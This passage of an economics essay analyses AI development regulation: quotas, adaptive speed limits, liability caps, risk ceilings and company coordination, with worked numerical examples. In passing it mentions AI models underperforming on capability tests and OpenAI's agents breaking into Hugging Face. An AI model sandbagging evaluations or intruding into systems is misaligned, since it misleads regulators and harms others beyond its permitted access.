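The proof begins with the case where the developer learns nothing. The regulator can then get at most the two sides' combined payoff minus what the developer would get by refusing to take part. The quota and tax achieve this maximum, because the developer goes to L\* and hands over its whole gain. No other schedule can guarantee more, since the developer might learn nothing under that schedule too.

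Learning never makes society worse off under the quota. The developer can always ignore what it learns, so learning cannot make taking part less attractive, and the developer still pays the tax. If it goes all the way to the quota, society gets the level it planned for. If it stops earlier, it must have become pessimistic, and because it always wants to go at least as far as society would, society must also prefer stopping there to continuing. The developer's beliefs can move up or down, but they average out to its initial belief, so society expects to do at least as well as it would if the developer learnt nothing.

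The tax should not rise with the level. A developer should continue until it gets bad news and then stop, but a charge for each further step could make it stop when society would want it to go on.

In the worst case, the regulator also gains nothing by asking the developer what it has learnt, because the developer has nothing to report. The theorem still holds if the developer decides how much to spend on research into the danger. If the regulator is unsure of the developer's payoffs, a fixed tax and a quota remain best, but the regulator must set them for the least favourable payoffs it considers possible.

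Koh and Sanguanmoo compare the policy to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test new products without immediately following all the usual rules. Regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had used sandboxes for financial technology by 2020, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. The comparison fits the freedom developers have within the limit, but it fits the limit itself less well, because the Act's sandboxes are voluntary and do not stop a developer outside them from building a more powerful model.

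### The danger of weak optimism

Without a quota, the developer may become confident enough to continue but not confident enough for society to want it to. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. At the quota of 1.79 in the worked case, the developer wants to continue if it thinks the technology is at least 86% likely to be beneficial, but society wants it to continue only above 92%. A developer that is 90% sure is therefore weakly optimistic. One that is 95% sure is strongly optimistic, and both it and society would gain if it could continue. The regulator can't tell these two developers apart, so it stops both at the quota.

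The worst way for the developer to learn is to grow more confident as long as no bad news arrives. Suppose that in the worked case the developer learns nothing until level 2.20. After that, if the technology is harmful, the developer discovers this at just the rate that keeps it willing to continue. The chance that the technology is harmful and the developer has not yet discovered it is then 0.9e⁻ˡ, which falls exactly as fast as the harm grows.

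Each further unit of development therefore brings society an expected gain of 0.9 and an expected harm of 1.8. If the technology can reach level 10, society's expected payoff falls from 0.18 to −6.8. The developer is no worse off, because it bears only half the harm, and that half equals its gain. With the quota, society's expected payoff would be 0.41 before counting the tax, however far the technology could go.

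A disaster that gives no warning would produce this kind of learning. A developer that has released several models without a catastrophe may reasonably conclude that the next one is safer than it had thought, but releasing a much more powerful model may still be wrong.

### What liability adds

Liability reduces the damage that weak optimism can do. Suppose courts raise the developer's share of the harm in the worked case from 0.5 to 0.8. At its initial belief, the developer now stops at 1.73 instead of 2.20, much closer to society's 1.50. If it learns in the worst way and the technology can reach level 10, society's expected payoff is −1.4 instead of −6.8. But the payoff still falls with every further unit, so the regulator needs a limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo's formula would set the quota at 1.61 and the tax at 0.81.

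In the liability appendix of the 2024 version, the two economists let the developer's payments depend on whether the technology is harmful, up to a cap M. The harm that the developer would otherwise ignore grows with the square of the level. The developer pays for all of this harm until the bill reaches M, and pays M at every higher level. The developer therefore wants what society wants below the level where the cap takes effect, but part of the wedge between their interests returns above it.

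Koh and Sanguanmoo take the liability rule as given, subtract the developer's expected payments from its utility, and apply the earlier theorem to the result. They do not calculate how much liability would help or look for the best combination of liability and taxes, which they leave to future work.

A numerical version of their example suggests that capped liability alone can have no effect. Suppose the technology is 90% likely to be beneficial. If it is, the developer and society gain 4 per unit. If it is harmful, at level l the developer loses l² and other people lose 4l². With a cap of 100, the developer pays for all the harm to others up to level 5. The best level for society is 3.6, which a fully liable developer would choose. But a developer with capped liability goes to 18, the same level it would choose with no liability. Above level 5, further harm does not increase the damages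 it owes, and the extra gains outweigh the 100 it might have to pay. The cap would have to exceed about 259 to change its choice.

A quota of 5 solves the problem. It keeps the developer from reaching the levels where its liability has run out, and of the levels still allowed, the developer prefers 3.6. Liability then gives it the right incentives below the quota, and the regulator does not have to know that 3.6 is the best level. This example does not quite fit the theorem, which assumes that the developer's payoff rises to a single peak and then falls. Here it has two peaks, at 3.6 and 18. Capped liability therefore does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions at this belief, although Koh and Sanguanmoo say that it does.

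### From a fixed quota to a speed limit

A fixed quota makes sense if the regulator learns nothing. In the 2024 model, a regulator that also learns should use an adaptive quota, which rises and falls with the regulator's confidence. The quota should depend on the regulator's own evidence, because the developer always has a reason to claim the technology is safe.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish two ways of learning about a technology. People can develop or use it more, which may lock in a dangerous technology, or wait while its level stays the same, which delays its benefits. In the version of the model that does not count tax revenue as a benefit, the best policy is a cap with no tax. The regulator sets the cap for each period based on everything it has learnt so far, at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.

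Suppose the payoffs in the first worked case arrive every year, and next year's payoffs count 90% as much as this year's. If nobody will learn anything, society should go to a level of 1.50 and stay there. If everyone will find out after a year whether the technology is harmful, society should go only to 0.86 in the first year, because a safe technology can move ahead later, while a harmful one will keep doing damage at the level it has already reached. A developer that bears half the harm would go to 1.56 in the first year, so the speed limit holds it back.

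Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guarantee whatever the developer learns, and for a wide range of developer preferences. They also show that society does not lose on average if the developer goes more slowly than the limit, which it may do because it has learnt something worrying or wants to keep its options open.

The policy also suits governments that cannot bind themselves, because it is time-consistent, meaning that the regulator would not want to replace it later, whatever has happened in the meantime. A permanent limit of 0.86 would not be time-consistent, because the government would want to lift it once the technology had proved safe, and developers would expect it to do so.

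Koh and Sanguanmoo describe three ways a policy can fail. The developer might speed up or stop to influence the regulator's next decision. The regulator might rule out the danger that justified the policy, or lose its reason to enforce the policy once the technology has advanced. If the number of possible technology levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that avoids all three problems and still gives the best guarantee. Some other policies give the same guarantee by setting the same caps and paying developers that reach them. But the regulator would later prefer to cancel the payment, because a developer with bad news would stop sooner without it.

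Time-consistency in this sense protects the policy only from changes in what the government knows. A new government that cared less about the risk would still raise the limit. So the speed limit is not a substitute for making the law hard to repeal.

Speed limits may also allow time for research or new laws that make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a harmful technology can become beneficial over time. They do not argue that governments should impose a strict limit now. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they wrote that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

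### Should society wait or experiment?

How strict a limit should be depends on how society learns. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find that a technology that can spread through many sectors should be adopted gradually while society learns about its risks. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that promises faster growth should spread more slowly, because society has more to lose. A rule that treats all sectors alike helps but is generally not enough, which favours tighter restrictions where misuse would do the most harm, for example in power grids rather than video games.

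Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that Acemoglu and Lensman assume society learns at the same pace whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans changes that assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025). If people discover a technology's harms only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting, which generally favours adopting it sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if society can withdraw a technology that turns out to be harmful.

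In the two-year example, suppose the technology must reach level 1.2 in the first year for people to learn whether it is harmful. A cap of 0.86 would prevent them from finding out. If a safe technology could rise to level 10 in the second year, society should allow 1.2 in the first year, because the benefit of finding out far outweighs the additional risk.

Both arguments can apply to the same model. An AI tutor may need to be widely used before anyone notices its effect on children, and a school can stop using it, which resembles the case Gans describes. Acemoglu and Lensman's caution is more appropriate for a model capable of designing viruses, because a company cannot take the model back once it is published, and researchers might learn about the danger from tests without publishing it. A regulator could therefore allow broad use while restricting particular capabilities or sectors.

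### Fixing the danger or fixing the dates

Several papers from late 2026 examine proposals to slow the development of advanced AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies Weitzman's comparison to two kinds of rule. A risk ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe each month and requires the developer to slow down as much as needed to stay under it. A rule on computing power, such as a minimum share for safety research, fixes the pace of development, and the risk depends on how well that research works.

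Gan again uses the AI Futures Project's illustrative scenario of 18 months of unregulated development and a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rival country would need about a year to catch up if development stopped, so a government can allow at most 12 months of delay. The ceiling on the three leading companies' combined hazard is about 5% a month.

Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. If research is as productive as Gan's scenario assumes and uses all the available computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the total is about 17 of the 30 available months. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises.

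Under one policy that works, the developer spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows the original development path. Because computing power keeps growing, after the delay the developer needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to develop at the original speed, and can devote the rest to safety. The developer keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. But customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years.

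If safety research turns out half as productive as assumed, development under Gan's ceiling takes 25 months longer than without regulation, and the government can no longer keep its promise about delay. Under a rule on computing power, development would stay on schedule, but the risk would be higher.

Slowing AI development can increase the danger. In Gan's model, an AI system already in use could cause a catastrophe in any month, and the danger ends when AI surpasses human experts. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that slows development steadily by 12 months raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems are in use for longer. A 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because early systems are fairly safe and the developer later has more computing power, so it gets through the dangerous stages faster. A pause after about month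 13 raises the risk.

These numbers assume that the danger ends when development ends. If models more capable than human experts stayed dangerous, reaching them sooner would not end the danger. The faster progress after an early pause could also add risk if rapid jumps in capability are especially dangerous.

To enforce a rule on computing power, a regulator has to know what the developer's chips are doing, but to enforce a ceiling on risk, it has to know the monthly risk of catastrophe. That risk depends on θ, the fact that nobody could prove. Outside assessors could estimate the risk, but a developer could dispute their estimate in court. Even if the three companies together stayed just below Gan's ceiling for 30 months, the chance of a catastrophe during that time would be 77%.

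### Might developers slow down by themselves?

A regulator would have less to do if developers restrained one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate g, with the companies' maximum speed set to 1. When the leading company passes the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

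If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, they pace themselves, which means keeping to the threshold when they are level. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Pacing can be better for both only if the effective risk of disaster is at least

(1 − g)(α − β),

where α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. For example, if profits grow by 30% a year when both race, and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the companies would have to fear a risk of at least 15% a year.

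Society would want companies to slow down at a lower level of risk than the companies would choose, because a disaster would destroy more than their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to cooperate if they counted some of the losses to society. Liability could therefore help slow a race even if it covered only part of the harm. At intermediate levels of risk, a government might only have to convince each company that the other will slow down too.

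Secrecy makes this harder. If companies see each other's progress only when a new model reaches customers, a company that breaks the understanding can build a large lead before its rival responds. A duty to disclose the capabilities of internal models would help the regulator and also help the companies watch each other.

Safety rules that leave companies free to choose their speed may achieve much less than coordination. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan finds that requiring each of three racing companies to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, compared with about 4% when the companies coordinate their capability research. Gan also concludes that the White House accord would not slow the race, because it audits safety but doesn't limit speed.

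### Can a regulator measure the level?

A quota requires the regulator to observe how far the developer has gone. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the level is a single number everyone can see. In practice, a government would probably use computing power, which is easier to measure than a model's danger but may be only loosely related to it.

If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a limit on computing power set today would, in three years, permit a capability that needs eight times that limit with today's methods. In the first worked case, if the regulator's measure missed 0.7 units of progress, a quota of 1.79 would allow 2.49. The developer would choose to stop at 2.20 anyway, so the quota would have no effect unless the developer became more optimistic.

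A regulator might also fail to see what a developer uses its chips for. Anthropic's prospectus describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use, as Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Outsiders can often tell training from serving customers, but safety research is harder to tell from research that makes models more capable, and some work does both.

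Capability tests would measure the danger more directly than computing use does, but they may miss what a model can do or give it a chance to underperform. A regulator could combine the two measures, for instance by requiring a review of any model that exceeded either a computing limit or a test-score limit. This would catch more of the dangerous models but also delay more of the harmless ones.

### The price of preparing for the worst

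A policy that gives the best guarantee can do badly when the worst case doesn't happen. Suppose the developer in the first worked case finds out at level 1 whether the technology is harmful, and the technology could reach level 10. Without a quota, the developer stops if the technology is harmful and continues if it is safe, and society's expected payoff is 8.5. A quota of 1.79 lowers that payoff by 7.4, to 1.1, mostly by holding back a safe technology.

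If the developer learns in the worst way instead, the quota raises society's payoff by about 7.3, from −6.8 to 0.4. If these were the only two possibilities, the regulator should impose the quota only if it thought the worst way was at least about 50% likely. A regulator with good evidence about how developers learn should use it instead of preparing only for the worst.

The regulator could avoid most of the loss if it also learned at level 1 that the technology was safe, because it could then lift the quota. Better evidence is therefore still useful, even under a policy designed to work without it. For example, evaluators inside a company could help the regulator distinguish strong optimism from weak optimism.

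### What a quota still needs from the law

A quota avoids much of the problem that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. In the first worked case, a developer certain that the technology was safe would gain 8.2 by moving from the quota to level 10. A fine slightly above 8.2 would deter it if the regulator always detected the violation. If the technology were harmful, the harm at level 10 would be about 44,000, which no court could collect. The regulator can also impose the fine before any harm occurs, while the developer still has money, and has to prove only that the developer exceeded the quota.

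The fixed tax in the 2024 model is harder to collect because the developer has to pay it before earning anything. A young company might be unable to pay even if society would benefit from its work. The later version is easier to use because it has no such tax.

Both versions still need legislation. Lawmakers have to agree on a measure of the level, an initial limit and a penalty. A limit fixed in the statute would soon be out of date, while an adaptive limit requires lawmakers to let an agency change it. Guerreiro and colleagues' policy, which permits a release or requires a limited test first, needs similar powers. None of the laws in California, New York and Illinois limits how powerful a model may be.

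Legislators would also have to decide how to apply a limit to competing companies, a question Koh and Sanguanmoo's model does not cover because it has only one developer. If every company could advance only by a fixed amount each year, the leader would keep its lead, and the law might protect it from competition. If the law instead set the same maximum level for every company, the others could catch up while the leader waited. The leader would have more reason to oppose this second limit, though the limit would probably do more for competition.

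A national limit would not bind developers abroad. Gan treats the lead over a foreign rival as a fixed number of months, but a rival might speed up when it saw the leader slow down, or slow down too if it feared the same disaster. A government that expected the rival to speed up would set a looser limit than the danger alone would justify, unless it could persuade the rival's government to adopt a limit too.
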